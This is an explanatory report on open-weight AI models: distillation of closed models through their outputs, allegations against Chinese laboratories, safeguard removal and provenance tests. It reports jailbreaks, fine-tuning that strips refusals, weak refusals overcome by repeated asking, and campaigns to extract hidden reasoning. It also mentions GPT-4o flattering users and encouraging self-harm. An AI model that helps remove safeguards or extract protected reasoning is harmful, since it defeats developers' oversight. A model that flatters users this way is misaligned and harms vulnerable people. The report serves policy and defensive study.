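# Open-weight AI models copied from closed systems: origins, removable safeguards and policy responses

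## Open weights, distillation and where safeguards sit

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run on their own machines and change. Most of the capable ones now come from Chinese developers. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) names GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. The strongest models are still closed. Companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep them on servers, and customers send requests and get answers without getting a copy of the model.

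A developer that collects enough of a closed model's answers can use them to train its own model to do some of what the closed one does. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) of doing this with its Claude models, using fraudulent accounts and violating its terms of service. All three publish open-weight models. Part of Anthropic's complaint is that abilities a closed developer protects with safeguards could end up in a model that has few safeguards and that nobody can recall.

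### Weights and degrees of openness

A language model turns the text it receives into numbers, combines them arithmetically with a very large set of stored numbers called weights, and turns the result back into text. Training adjusts the weights over many examples until the model produces the outputs the developer wants.

Anyone with a copy of a model's weights has the model itself, without having paid to train it. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), training gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released in August 2025, took 2.1 million hours of computing on high-end graphics processors. The finished model is a file of about 65 gigabytes that can run on a single such processor.

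According to a 2024 report by the NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, publishing a model's weights lets people customise it in ways the developer never planned, with far less skill, money and computing power than training one from scratch would take. The developer can no longer see what users do or rescind their access. Users can run the model on hardware of their own choosing, which keeps a hospital's or a bank's data in house but also keeps misuse out of view. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, the UK government's model tester, counts it as an advantage of open weights that no provider can alter or retire a model people have come to depend on, though this also means that no provider can retire a dangerous one.

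Version 1.0 of the Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition requires the weights, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Many people use "open source" more loosely, for all open-weight models. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, classifies the Pythia and OLMo models as open source and Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM as open-weight. NVIDIA's Nemotron models fall somewhere between, because NVIDIA publishes much, but not all, of its training data.

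The difference between open-source and weights-only releases affects how easily outsiders can tell whether a model was copied. The Open Source Initiative's definition calls for developers to disclose where their training data came from, so a developer that complied would have to reveal whether it had trained on a rival's outputs. A weights-only release can leave the data and development history opaque, as Scientific American notes in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Outsiders then have to infer the model's provenance (where its weights, training data and capabilities came from) from indirect evidence.

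### The places a safeguard can sit

A safeguard is any measure that stops a model from helping with serious harm, such as making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks. Developers of closed models use several safeguards at once, and some remain much more effective than others when the weights are made public.

| Safeguard | How it works | Once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
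| Filtering of training data | The developer leaves hazardous material out, so the model never learns it | Stays, until someone teaches the model the missing knowledge or supplies it in a document |
| Refusal training | Further training teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests | Stays in the file, but whoever holds the weights can train it away |
| Classifiers | Separate programs screen requests and answers, and block dangerous ones | Gone: users can leave them out |
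| Monitoring | The developer watches the traffic on its servers for signs of misuse | Gone: private copies send nothing back |
| Identity checks and account bans | The developer decides who may use the model | Gone: nobody needs an account |
| Patches and withdrawal | The developer fixes a weakness later, or takes the model offline | Gone for every copy already downloaded |

Classifiers, monitoring and bans are deployment safeguards, which operate on the developer's servers rather than inside the model. The developer of an open-weight model, or any other company that hosts it, can still apply them to its own paid service, but they bind only that service's customers. Some developers publish a content filter alongside the weights. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes such filters as trivial to disable, though still useful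 against accidents and unsophisticated users. Licences are weaker still. Some, like those for Meta's Llama models, include an acceptable-use policy, but the NTIA warns that such restrictions can be hard to enforce, and Lambert remarks that many licence terms have never come before a court.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases that show what losing the power to patch a model means in practice. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, outside testers found that the new version flattered users and encouraged self-harm, and the company went back to the earlier version. A developer could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month. Removing a model from the main distribution sites slows its spread but does not delete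 the copies people already have. Models can also spread without those sites. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral model over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that the NTIA describes as built to escape any one party's control.

A developer can also delay releasing the weights. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the Chinese company Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 because of the model's skill at cyberattacks. It contrasts these temporary guardrails with the standing registration requirements that OpenAI and Anthropic place on their most cyber-capable models. During the delay, the developer can monitor and restrict use much as a closed developer would, but after release the only safeguards it has are those built into the weights.

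That leaves data filtering and refusal training, both of which OpenAI used on gpt-oss. Refusal training is more common and more fragile; the UK AI Security Institute calls it "often easily reversible" for someone with the weights. Researchers use the term tamper resistance for how much effort someone with the weights needs to undo a safeguard. Casper and colleagues hold that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so defenders can at most make removal burdensome.

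### Four ways one model can derive from another

**Distillation** is training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The student does not receive the teacher's weights and may have a quite different internal design. The method is common and mostly uncontroversial, and Anthropic says that leading laboratories routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. Distillation is unauthorised when it breaks the teacher's terms of use or access rules. Critics call this "illicit" distillation or an "attack". Anthropic, for example, alleges that Moonshot used hundreds of fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers on tasks such as coding and using software tools. It says this was one of three campaigns that together involved more than 16 million exchanges.

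**Fine-tuning** means further training of published weights. The US company Cursor made its coding model Composer 2 this way in March 2026, starting from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that Cursor trained the Kimi weights first on a large body of code and then by reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot's Kimi Tech* (eWeek, 2026) reports that Cursor left Kimi out of its launch announcement and confirmed the connection only after users spotted traces of it. A Cursor executive said the base model accounted for about a quarter of the total computing. Moonshot congratulated Cursor and described the arrangement as an authorised commercial partnership, in a statement reproduced by the blogger Simon Willison (2026).

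**Merging** combines the weights of two or more models into a new one and needs no new training data. DeepSeek's models divide part of their work among many sub-networks, called experts. *Assembly of Experts* (2025) describes DeepSeek-R1T-Chimera, which combines the experts from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 with nearly everything else from its general model V3-0324. The hybrid performed competitively on its developers' tests of mathematics, coding and conversation.

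**Theft or leak** gives the weights themselves to people the developer did not choose. The NTIA cites the case of a Meta language model that leaked online in March 2023.

These routes can follow one another. A laboratory might distil a closed model into an open-weight one, which a second company fine-tunes and a third merges with another model. By then, the original model's influence may be very hard to trace. The routes also differ in which safeguards they preserve. A leaked model keeps its refusal training, and fine-tuned or merged models start from weights that may include some refusal training. A distilled model acquires only the behaviour that appears in its teacher's answers. None of these routes preserves deployment safeguards, because they were never part of the model.

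### Jailbreaks and safeguard removal

A jailbreak is an input, typically a cleverly worded one, that gets a model to answer a request it has learned to refuse, without changing the model's weights. People often use the term more loosely for any way around a model's refusals, including methods that do change the weights. Jailbreaks can work on both closed and open-weight models, but a closed model's developer may notice them in its traffic, block them with a classifier and ban the accounts involved.

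Safeguard removal changes a model's weights so that it no longer refuses requests. Users then don't need to trick the model into complying, and the altered copy can be shared like any other file. Casper and colleagues report that there are now thousands of open-weight text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards.

Some closed developers let customers fine-tune a private version of a model on the company's own servers, and the NTIA notes that users can get around safeguards this way too. This changes the weights, but the developer still hosts the resulting model and can shut it down.

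A common measure of both jailbreaks and safeguard removals is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers under a given attack. A high rate does not establish uplift, which is how much those answers would improve a person's chance of carrying out a harmful task.

### The argument

The full case against open-weight copies of closed models has four premises, and Anthropic comes close to stating them all in its 2026 post.

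1. Some open-weight models owe much of their capability to closed models, because their developers trained them on closed models' outputs.
2. The closed models' safeguards do not come across with the capability.
3. Anyone with the weights can cheaply remove whatever safeguards they contain, and nobody can recall a release.
4. The capabilities add real danger to what people could already do.

*Conclusion:* copying from closed models into open-weight ones puts dangerous capabilities permanently within anyone's reach, without the protections that their first developers gave them.

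Each premise can fail while the others hold, and it matters which one fails. Anthropic maintains that the Chinese laboratories' advances depend in significant part on American models. If that is wrong, and the laboratories owe their results mainly to their own research, a capable open-weight model with removable safeguards would be just as dangerous. Stopping the copying would do little to reduce that danger, because it would come from releasing the model, regardless of how the model was developed.

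The claim that safeguards do not carry over to a distilled model is true almost by definition for classifiers, monitoring and bans, but less certain for refusals. A student model might learn to refuse from its teacher's answers, or its developer might add refusal training. Anthropic is inconsistent on this point in its post, writing first that illicitly distilled models "lack necessary safeguards" and then, more cautiously, that they are "unlikely to retain" them. When the UK AI Security Institute tested DeepSeek V4-Pro on cyber tasks in 2026, the model occasionally refused, but the refusals were weak, and the testers got past them by asking a few more times.

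That released weights cannot be recalled is about as certain as anything in this debate. That safeguards are easy to remove is an empirical finding, and it could change. The UK AI Security Institute, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford found that filtering hazardous material out of the training data was more than ten times as effective at resisting malicious fine-tuning as defences added after training. If a model never learned the dangerous material, it can provide little of it even after its refusals are removed.

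The danger of these capabilities is usually judged by marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing tools and models already allow. The NTIA compares a future open-weight release with closed models, other technology such as search engines, and the open-weight models already in circulation. A drawback of this standard is that every release makes the next similar one look safer. The NTIA adds that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

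OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss-120b show that a model can have removable safeguards and still pose little marginal risk. The company trained internal versions to be as dangerous as it could make them in biology and cyberattack, and its safety advisers concluded that neither reached its threshold for "High" capability. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model, unmodified, nearly matched the altered version. But gpt-oss-120b dates from August 2025. By July 2026, the best closed models had improved a great deal, and the UK AI Security Institute put the leading open-weight models only four to seven months behind them in cyber capability.

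## How a closed model's capabilities are copied through its outputs

The argument's first premise is that some open-weight models got much of their capability from closed ones. Its plausibility depends on how much a model can learn when its developer has only the closed model's outputs. The best evidence in 2023 suggested it could learn rather little, but later experiments suggest it can learn a lot, at least for reasoning and coding.

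### From probabilities to text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which may have a hundred thousand entries or more, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities.

Geoffrey Hinton, Oriol Vinyals and Jeff Dean gave distillation its classic form in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). Their student learns to match the teacher's full set of probabilities. Write $p_T(v \mid x, y_{<t})$ for the probability that the teacher gives to token $v$ after a request $x$ and the part of the answer already written, $y_{<t}$, and write $p_S$ for the student's probability. Training then minimises

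$$L_{\text{full}} = \sum_t \sum_v p_T(v \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\log \frac{p_T(v \mid x, y_{<t})}{p_S(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The inner sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one set of probabilities differs from another. It is zero when the student and teacher assign the same probability to every token. The student also learns from unlikely tokens. A teacher completing "The capital of Australia is" might put 95% on Canberra, 4% on Sydney and almost nothing on Tuesday. A student that matches all three numbers learns that Sydney is a more plausible answer than Tuesday, as well as that Canberra is the right one.

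Customers of a closed model usually get only the text. A developer who wants to distil from it writes or collects a large set of requests, sends them to the teacher, saves the answers and throws out the bad ones. The developer then trains the student, normally an existing base model, to predict the saved answers token by token:

$$L_{\text{text}} = -\sum_t \log p_S(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad y \sim p_T(\cdot \mid x)$$

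Here $y$ is an answer the teacher gave, and the loss falls as the student assigns higher probability to each token in $y$.

Averaged over all the answers the teacher might give, $L_{\text{text}}$ equals $L_{\text{full}}$ plus a constant that the student cannot affect, so the same student minimises both. Copying from text alone is less efficient, because one saved answer shows that the teacher wrote "Canberra", and only many repetitions would show how often it writes "Sydney". Hiding the probabilities therefore makes copying slower without preventing it. In *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, writes that what the student can do depends partly on how many outputs the copier obtains and how much computing power is available for training on them.

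### Reasoning traces, grades and practice tasks

Many recent models work through a problem in writing before they answer it. This written reasoning, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, is far richer training material than the answer alone. For a competition mathematics problem whose answer is a single number, the trace can run to thousands of tokens and include false starts, checks and the method that finally worked.

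OpenAI and Anthropic therefore withhold the raw trace from customers. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* describes an operation, active from early July 2026, that tried to obtain this "protected reasoning" by manipulating the company's models, without breaking encryption or entering a database. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek had Claude write out, step by step, the reasoning behind completed answers. Such a reconstruction may not match how the model reached the answer, but it can still be good training material.

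A teacher can also serve as a grader. For reinforcement learning, something has to score the student's own answers. A computer can score a sum or a short program automatically. For an essay or a research plan the developer needs a judge, and a strong model with a marking scheme will do. The student then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p_S(\cdot \mid x)}\big[\, r_T(x, y) \,\big]$$

where $r_T$ is the teacher's score. The expectation now runs over the student's answers rather than the teacher's, so the student need not train on a word that the teacher wrote. Grades are short, which makes them cheap to buy. And because recognising a good answer is often easier than producing one, a student could in principle end up better at a task than the model that graded it.

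Reinforcement learning also needs many problems whose solutions can be checked automatically, and a strong model can write these too. One example is a broken program with tests that only a correct repair will pass. Anthropic says that some of the traffic it detected was meant to produce tens of thousands of such tasks. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) adds that Zhipu, known abroad as Z.ai, used Claude to write tasks, solutions and tests, to score and filter training data, and to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected. According to the same report, Alibaba used Claude to help build the environments in which its Qwen models are trained.

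"Copying" describes some of these methods only loosely. When a closed model writes exercises and a student model learns by attempting them, the closed model is doing the kind of work a research engineer does. The student's skill depends on that help but isn't copied from the closed model's answers.

### What three laboratories allegedly collected

Anthropic's February 2026 disclosure describes more than 16 million exchanges made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributed the accounts to the three firms largely from network addresses and request metadata, and it divides the exchanges as follows.

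| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it sought, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning on varied tasks; grading against marking schemes; reworded versions of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Multi-step reasoning and tool use; coding and data analysis; operating a computer; computer vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Multi-step coding; using and coordinating tools |

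MiniMax accounts for about four fifths of the total. Anthropic noticed that campaign while it was still running, before MiniMax had released the model it was training. Anthropic says that when a new Claude model came out, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Moonshot targeted reasoning traces in a later phase. DeepSeek's share was tiny by comparison, and part of it had little to do with acquiring Claude's abilities. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek probably used the politically sensitive material to train its own models to steer conversations away from censored subjects.

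The alleged volumes have since grown much larger. In its September report, Anthropic attributes over 151 million exchanges between May and July 2026 to Alibaba, over 23 million in the same months to Moonshot, and over 12.1 million in 14 days of July to DeepSeek. There is also some evidence from Chinese sources. For *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals As Chip Curbs Bite* (2026), Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, recruitment notices and other documents, and found developers using the output of American models in increasingly sophisticated ways.

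### What the answers would cost

Anthropic's February post gives the number of exchanges but not their cost. As a rough estimate, if each of MiniMax's 13 million exchanges produced 2,000 tokens of output, and output cost $15 per million tokens, the total would be 26 billion tokens, costing $390,000.

Both assumptions could be very wrong. The review *Claude Opus 4.8* gives that model's price as $25 per million output tokens, which would raise the total to $650,000. Customers also pay for input, and a coding agent sends long stretches of code with each request. Input would add $1.3 million at 20,000 tokens per exchange and Opus 4.8's price of $5 per million tokens. The total would still be under $2 million. For comparison, the 2.1 million processor-hours used for gpt-oss-120b would cost about $4.2 million at an assumed $2 an hour.

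These sums cover only the collection of answers. To produce a finished model, MiniMax would still need a base model, the computing power to train it further, and researchers who knew how to use the data. But the example shows that money is no great obstacle to collecting answers on this scale. The actual cost may have been even lower, since Anthropic says the networks behind such campaigns often use stolen payment cards and access keys.

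### How much capability copying explains

An early study, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), found that models trained on ChatGPT's answers picked up its confident, well-organised style without the knowledge behind it. Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned open models of 1.5 to 13 billion weights on datasets of up to 150 million tokens. Human raters judged about 70% of one imitation model's answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of factual knowledge, coding and problem-solving, the imitation models closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT, except on tasks that the training data covered heavily. Starting from a stronger base model helped far more than adding imitation data.

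In January 2025, DeepSeek distilled its own reasoning model, R1, into six existing Qwen and Llama models. According to The Sequence (2026), a newsletter on AI research, DeepSeek had R1 generate about 800,000 worked solutions, filtered them for correctness and readability, and fine-tuned the six models on them without any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek's paper on R1 reports that a Qwen model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on a 2024 American mathematics competition after training on R1's solutions, while a base model of the same size scored 47% after large-scale reinforcement learning instead.

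Imitation worked much better the second time partly because the base models had improved a great deal, but the training data had also changed. Gudibande's student models were trained mostly on conclusions, while DeepSeek's were trained on worked steps that had been filtered for correctness. Worked steps can teach a method, such as how to check one's algebra, that is useful on thousands of problems, whereas a fact about Australian geography helps only with questions on that subject. MiniMax also collected far more text, over 150 times as much as the largest dataset in the 2023 experiment contained, on the assumptions in the cost example.

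R1 is a favourable case, because DeepSeek owned the teacher and could use its complete traces. Anthropic has since tested copying with less than the complete traces. A student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, while one trained on summaries of that reasoning scored 71.8%, according to 许's *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, an article for the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O’Shei, 2026) reports that OpenAI found a difference in the same direction for coding and defensive security work.

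The 8.6-point difference in Anthropic's test measures the benefit of training a student model on full traces instead of summaries. Measuring the overall effect of distillation would also require the same student's score before any of this training. The student trained on summaries still scored 71.8%, so summaries may be quite useful to a copier.

Anthropic says its own research found that distillation from a frontier model helped a student model gain dangerous capabilities in biology and cyberattacks, even when the collected exchanges contained little about either subject. If that holds up, a teacher model that refuses every hazardous question can still make its students more dangerous, because general reasoning ability carries over.

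So copying can transfer real ability, but it is much harder to tell how much of the ability of DeepSeek's, Moonshot's or Alibaba's released models came that way. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) argues that distillation accounts for less of it than many people in Washington would like to believe. Fedasiuk cites Nathan Lambert's essay *The Distillation Panic* as support for the view that distillation helps Chinese laboratories get reasoning behaviour started, and adds that they also do serious engineering research. According to Fedasiuk, R1's gain in efficiency came mainly from a change in reinforcement learning, and Moonshot developed its "agent swarming", in which many copies of a model work on a task together, by itself. Fedasiuk writes that stopping the copying would "slow, not stop" Chinese progress.

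Some of the numbers support this view. The 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic attributed to DeepSeek in February amount to less than a fifth of the examples that DeepSeek used to distil R1 into its small models. So little data seems unlikely to account for a frontier model. This argument doesn't apply to the 12.1 million exchanges that DeepSeek allegedly made in two weeks of July, but those came far too late to explain the company's earlier successes.

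Anthropic argues the opposite, that the advances depend in significant part on American models. It wrote in February that outsiders who cannot see the extraction mistake the results for homegrown innovation. Its September report alleges that Alibaba used harvested reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Wildeford's *China Is Reverse-Engineering America's Best AI Models* recounts that OpenAI has reported attempts to recreate its entire training pipeline. US officials have sided with the companies. Fedasiuk reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke in July 2026 of finding "watermarks" of American models in many Chinese ones, and that the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of copying Anthropic's Fable model in connection with Kimi K3.

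These are mostly claims that copying took place, and neither they nor benchmark trends measure what it achieved. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* charts the gap between the best American and Chinese models on an index of more than 50 benchmarks. The gap shrank from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, when R1 appeared, then widened to about 9 by November 2025. SCSP, a Washington think tank that wants stronger protection for American models, acknowledges that a narrowing gap cannot show whether the cause was distillation or Chinese engineering.

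The direct test would be to train the same model with and without the teacher's data and compare the results. Only the accused laboratories could run this test on their own models. Until one does, the two positions could both be partly right, since a laboratory can save months by distilling and also do original work. It also needs good engineers to get much out of 26 billion tokens of another model's answers. DeepSeek's R1 paper says that distillation is economical and effective, but that going beyond the current frontier may still take stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning. The experiments give good reason to think that copying speeds up followers, especially in reasoning and coding, but not that followers would stop progressing without it.

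### Technical defences and what they cost honest users

**Detection** is difficult because a single request from a distiller can look ordinary, and many honest customers also build training data. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that OpenAI itself offers companies tools to distil its models into custom versions. Developers therefore have to look for patterns across many requests and accounts. According to Anthropic, the typical signs are huge volume in a few narrow areas, repetitive structure, and the kind of content most useful for training. Anthropic runs classifiers to detect these patterns, shares technical indicators with other laboratories and cloud providers, and has tightened checks on educational, security-research and start-up accounts.

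许 reports that by October 2026 Anthropic had banned tens of thousands of accounts, some of them within two hours of their first attempt. The classifiers that block attempts to extract reasoning wrongly stop fewer than 0.1% of requests. On a service handling 100 million honest requests, that could still mean nearly 100,000 mistakes. Since 24 September Anthropic has also tried to make repeated attempts expensive by charging for blocked requests, as long as the safeguard that blocks them has an error rate under 0.1%. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) points out that a legitimate customer can therefore pay for a request and get no answer. Customers whose accounts look suspicious may also have to prove their identity.

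Blocking distillers also loses the developer revenue, since they are paying customers. Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens' worth of such traffic. At Opus 4.8's list prices, each trillion would have brought in between $5 million and $25 million, depending on the mix of input and output. If only one company blocks distillers, they may just go elsewhere. Anthropic reports that Zhipu tried to copy Fable's cyberattack skills, gave up because of its safeguards, and moved to the older Claude Opus 4.6 and to another American company's model.

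**Hiding or locking the reasoning** protects the most valuable part of the data. Claude now gives customers summaries of its reasoning and keeps the full version encrypted. The model still needs its earlier reasoning to continue in applications that run over many turns, so Anthropic introduced what it calls preserved thinking. Developers with accounts created after 31 August 2026 cannot edit the conversation that comes before a piece of Claude's reasoning. Older Claude models cannot read the reasoning of newer ones, and only the organisation that made the original request can use Claude Sonnet 5.5's reasoning.

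Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites early evidence that its new methods have cut the data distillers harvest by around 90 to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) quotes the company's equivalent figure for reasoning tokens, "10 to 100 times lower" than before. Both figures depend on how well Anthropic can detect distillers. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published in November, describes a similar layered approach. O'Shei reports that in OpenAI's internal attack tests, attempts to extract protected reasoning from earlier in a conversation succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra.

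Honest developers immediately have to rewrite software that edits past conversations. Hiding the reasoning to keep capabilities from spreading may matter more, because it can make the model harder for customers to supervise. O'Shei argues that users pay for the reasoning tokens and need them to supervise autonomous systems. O'Shei concedes that a trace does not always accurately show what the model is doing, but argues that it is often the first sign that something is going wrong, and that without it a faulty process can run longer before anyone steps in.

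**Altering the output** leaves the reasoning visible but makes it poor training material. Savani, Trockman and colleagues (2025), in *Antidistillation Sampling*, do this by changing how the teacher picks each token. The defender keeps a small stand-in for the unknown student, plus a second copy of it whose weights the defender has nudged so that it does worse on some test. If the nudged copy finds a token more likely than the ordinary copy does, then training on that token should push a student in the harmful direction. The teacher draws its next token with probability proportional to

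$$\exp\!\left( \frac{\log p_T(v)}{\tau} + \lambda \, \frac{\log p_{\text{worse}}(v) - \log p_{\text{stand-in}}(v)}{\varepsilon} \right)$$

The first term keeps the text close to what the teacher would have written, with $\tau$ controlling how random the choice is. The second favours the harmful tokens. The size of the nudge is $\varepsilon$, and $\lambda$ sets how much weight the defender gives the second term. *Antidistillation Sampling* reports that, on two standard collections of mathematics problems, students trained on these traces did significantly worse than students trained on normal ones at the same level of teacher accuracy. In *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting*, Ma, Yeoh and colleagues (2026) modify traces that the teacher has already produced, both to spoil them as training data and to plant a watermark that could later show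 up in a student.

With this defence, honest users get reasoning that the developer has deliberately made less natural, which makes it less useful to anyone who reads it to check the answer. Setting $\lambda$ too high also reduces accuracy, and running the two stand-ins takes extra computing power. Customers who distil with permission would need separate, unaltered traces. The protection may also be weaker than it first appears. *The Distillation Game* (2026) tested such defences against students that adapt to them. The students recovered substantially more capability than the usual tests had suggested. A defence that needs much less computing power was nearly as robust and left the traces more readable, but strong distillation "remains difficult to stop".

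The surest protection against copying is not to sell access to a model, though this also denies its benefits to honest users. Anthropic says it has seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which the general public cannot use.

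## How to establish that one model derives from another

When Anthropic accuses Moonshot of distilling Claude, it claims that somebody collected Claude's answers in bulk, that Moonshot was behind it, that Moonshot trained a particular model on the answers, and that the model improved as a result. Each claim needs its own evidence. A company's server logs can be very good evidence of who collected which answers, but they don't show what happened to the answers afterwards.

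| Evidence | Who can examine it | What it can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account records (network addresses, request metadata, payments) | The teacher's developer, cloud providers, resellers | Linked accounts collected answers in bulk, and sometimes who ran them | Resellers hide the real customer |
| A model naming itself as another | Anyone | Text by or about the other model was in the training data | The web is full of such text |
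| Similar outputs | Anyone who can query both models | The two are closer than unrelated models usually are | They may share data or a teacher, and similarity has no direction |
| A watermark in the student | Whoever holds the key | The student trained on marked text | The text may have arrived by way of the web |
| Similar weights | Anyone with both sets of weights | The models share an ancestor | Misses distillation entirely |
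| Declared lineage (model cards, licences) | Anyone | What the developer admits | Developers can leave things out |

### Account records

The accusers rely mainly on account records. In September 2026, three US security agencies issued an advisory describing the typical signs. SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) summarises these as accounts with similar registration and payment details, frequent switching between models, heavy use of resellers, and thousands to millions of queries on a single topic.

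These signs are good evidence that many accounts belong to one operation, but identifying the operator is harder. American developers restrict access from China, and a grey market of resellers, known as "transfer stations", gets around the restrictions. A programmer in Beijing who wants help with code may use the same reseller as a laboratory collecting training data, and both will reach Anthropic's servers from the reseller's address. A reseller could also keep the answers that pass through it and sell them, so a laboratory could train on Claude's output without having an account.

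### An output test and a weight test

Outsiders without access to the logs have to work from the models themselves. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolic, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) describes a test that only requires sending requests to the models. The tester gives the suspect model and its alleged parent the same prompts and counts how often they choose the same next token. Any two competent models will agree fairly often, so the tester uses a group of unrelated models as a baseline and checks whether the suspect and the alleged parent agree significantly more than that.

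In two collections containing over 600 models in all, 90–95% of the pairs that the test flagged as parent and child were correct, and the test found 80–90% of the true pairs. That is good enough to justify a closer look, but with one in every ten to twenty accusations wrong, it would be a poor basis for sanctions. The share of wrong accusations would also rise if someone ran the test on a larger pool of mostly unrelated models. The models in the experiment had at most 4 billion weights, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion. Most importantly, the test is meant to detect models built from a parent's weights, for example by fine-tuning, and a model trained only on another model's text may resemble it much less.

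Comparing weights gives far stronger results where it applies. Each layer of a neural network contains thousands of units in an arbitrary order, and reordering them along with their connections doesn't change what the model computes. There is therefore no reason for unit 512 in one model to resemble unit 512 in another that was trained separately, whereas a fine-tuned model keeps its parent's order.

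Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) turn this into a test in *Independence Tests for Language Models*. They make $N$ shuffled copies of model $A$, and count how many of them resemble model $B$ at least as closely as the unshuffled $A$ does:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\, i : s(\pi_i A, B) \ge s(A, B) \,\}}{N + 1}$$

Here $s$ measures similarity and $\pi_i A$ is the $i$-th shuffled copy. If the models are independent, the original order of $A$ is no more likely than a shuffled one to give a high similarity, so $p$ will be 0.01 or lower at most 1% of the time. That limit on false accusations holds even if the models trained on the same data. In a comparison of all 210 pairs of 21 open-weight models, the test correctly identified every related pair.

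A dishonest developer could defeat this version by shuffling the units before publishing the model. The researchers therefore built a second test that first works out which units behave alike. It lacks the first version's exact guarantee, but in their experiments it reliably found related models and could trace individual parts of one model to another.

Neither version of the weight test can detect distillation. A student model trained on Claude's text starts from its own weights, so the test would correctly classify the two models as independent. Nobody outside Anthropic could run the test on Claude, either.

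Watermarks come closest to filling this gap. The teacher uses a secret key to favour certain tokens very slightly, and a student that trains on enough of the text picks up the same preference. In *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024), Sander, Fernandez and colleagues detected this preference in an open-weight student with a chance of false alarm below 1 in 100,000, even when only 5% of the student's training text was watermarked. But the method works only if the teacher's developer started watermarking its output before the copying began. A positive result also shows only that the student trained on watermarked text, which could have come from customers' posts online rather than from fraudulent accounts.

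### When a model calls itself Claude

Users sometimes find one company's model introducing itself as another's. How strongly this suggests distillation depends on how often a model that was never distilled would do the same. The web now contains many conversations with Claude and ChatGPT, and a model trained on web pages may have learned that an AI assistant is probably called one of those names.

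Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model distilled from Claude has a 50% chance of calling itself Claude in some test, and an undistilled one has a 20% chance. Someone who thought beforehand that distillation was as likely as not should then believe in it with probability

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.2 \times 0.5} = \frac{0.25}{0.35} \approx 71\%$$

That is a real increase, but nowhere near proof. On the same numbers, a sceptic who started at 20% would move to 38%, and someone who started at 90% would move to 96%, so both could take the evidence seriously and still disagree. Asking the same model a hundred more times would not help much, because whatever put the name into its training data affects all the answers. Finding a watermark that appears in half of distilled models and one in a thousand other models (again invented numbers) would move someone who started at 50%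 to 99.8%.

### Kimi K3 and Fable

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published the weights on 27 July. On 22 July, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the company on X of distilling Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to build it. The German broadcaster DW reports that he cited information held by the US government and described an internal system at Moonshot that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026) reports that he called ordinary distillation legitimate and even "vital". But he presented no evidence that Fable's outputs had gone into K3, as Chow (2026) points out in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*.

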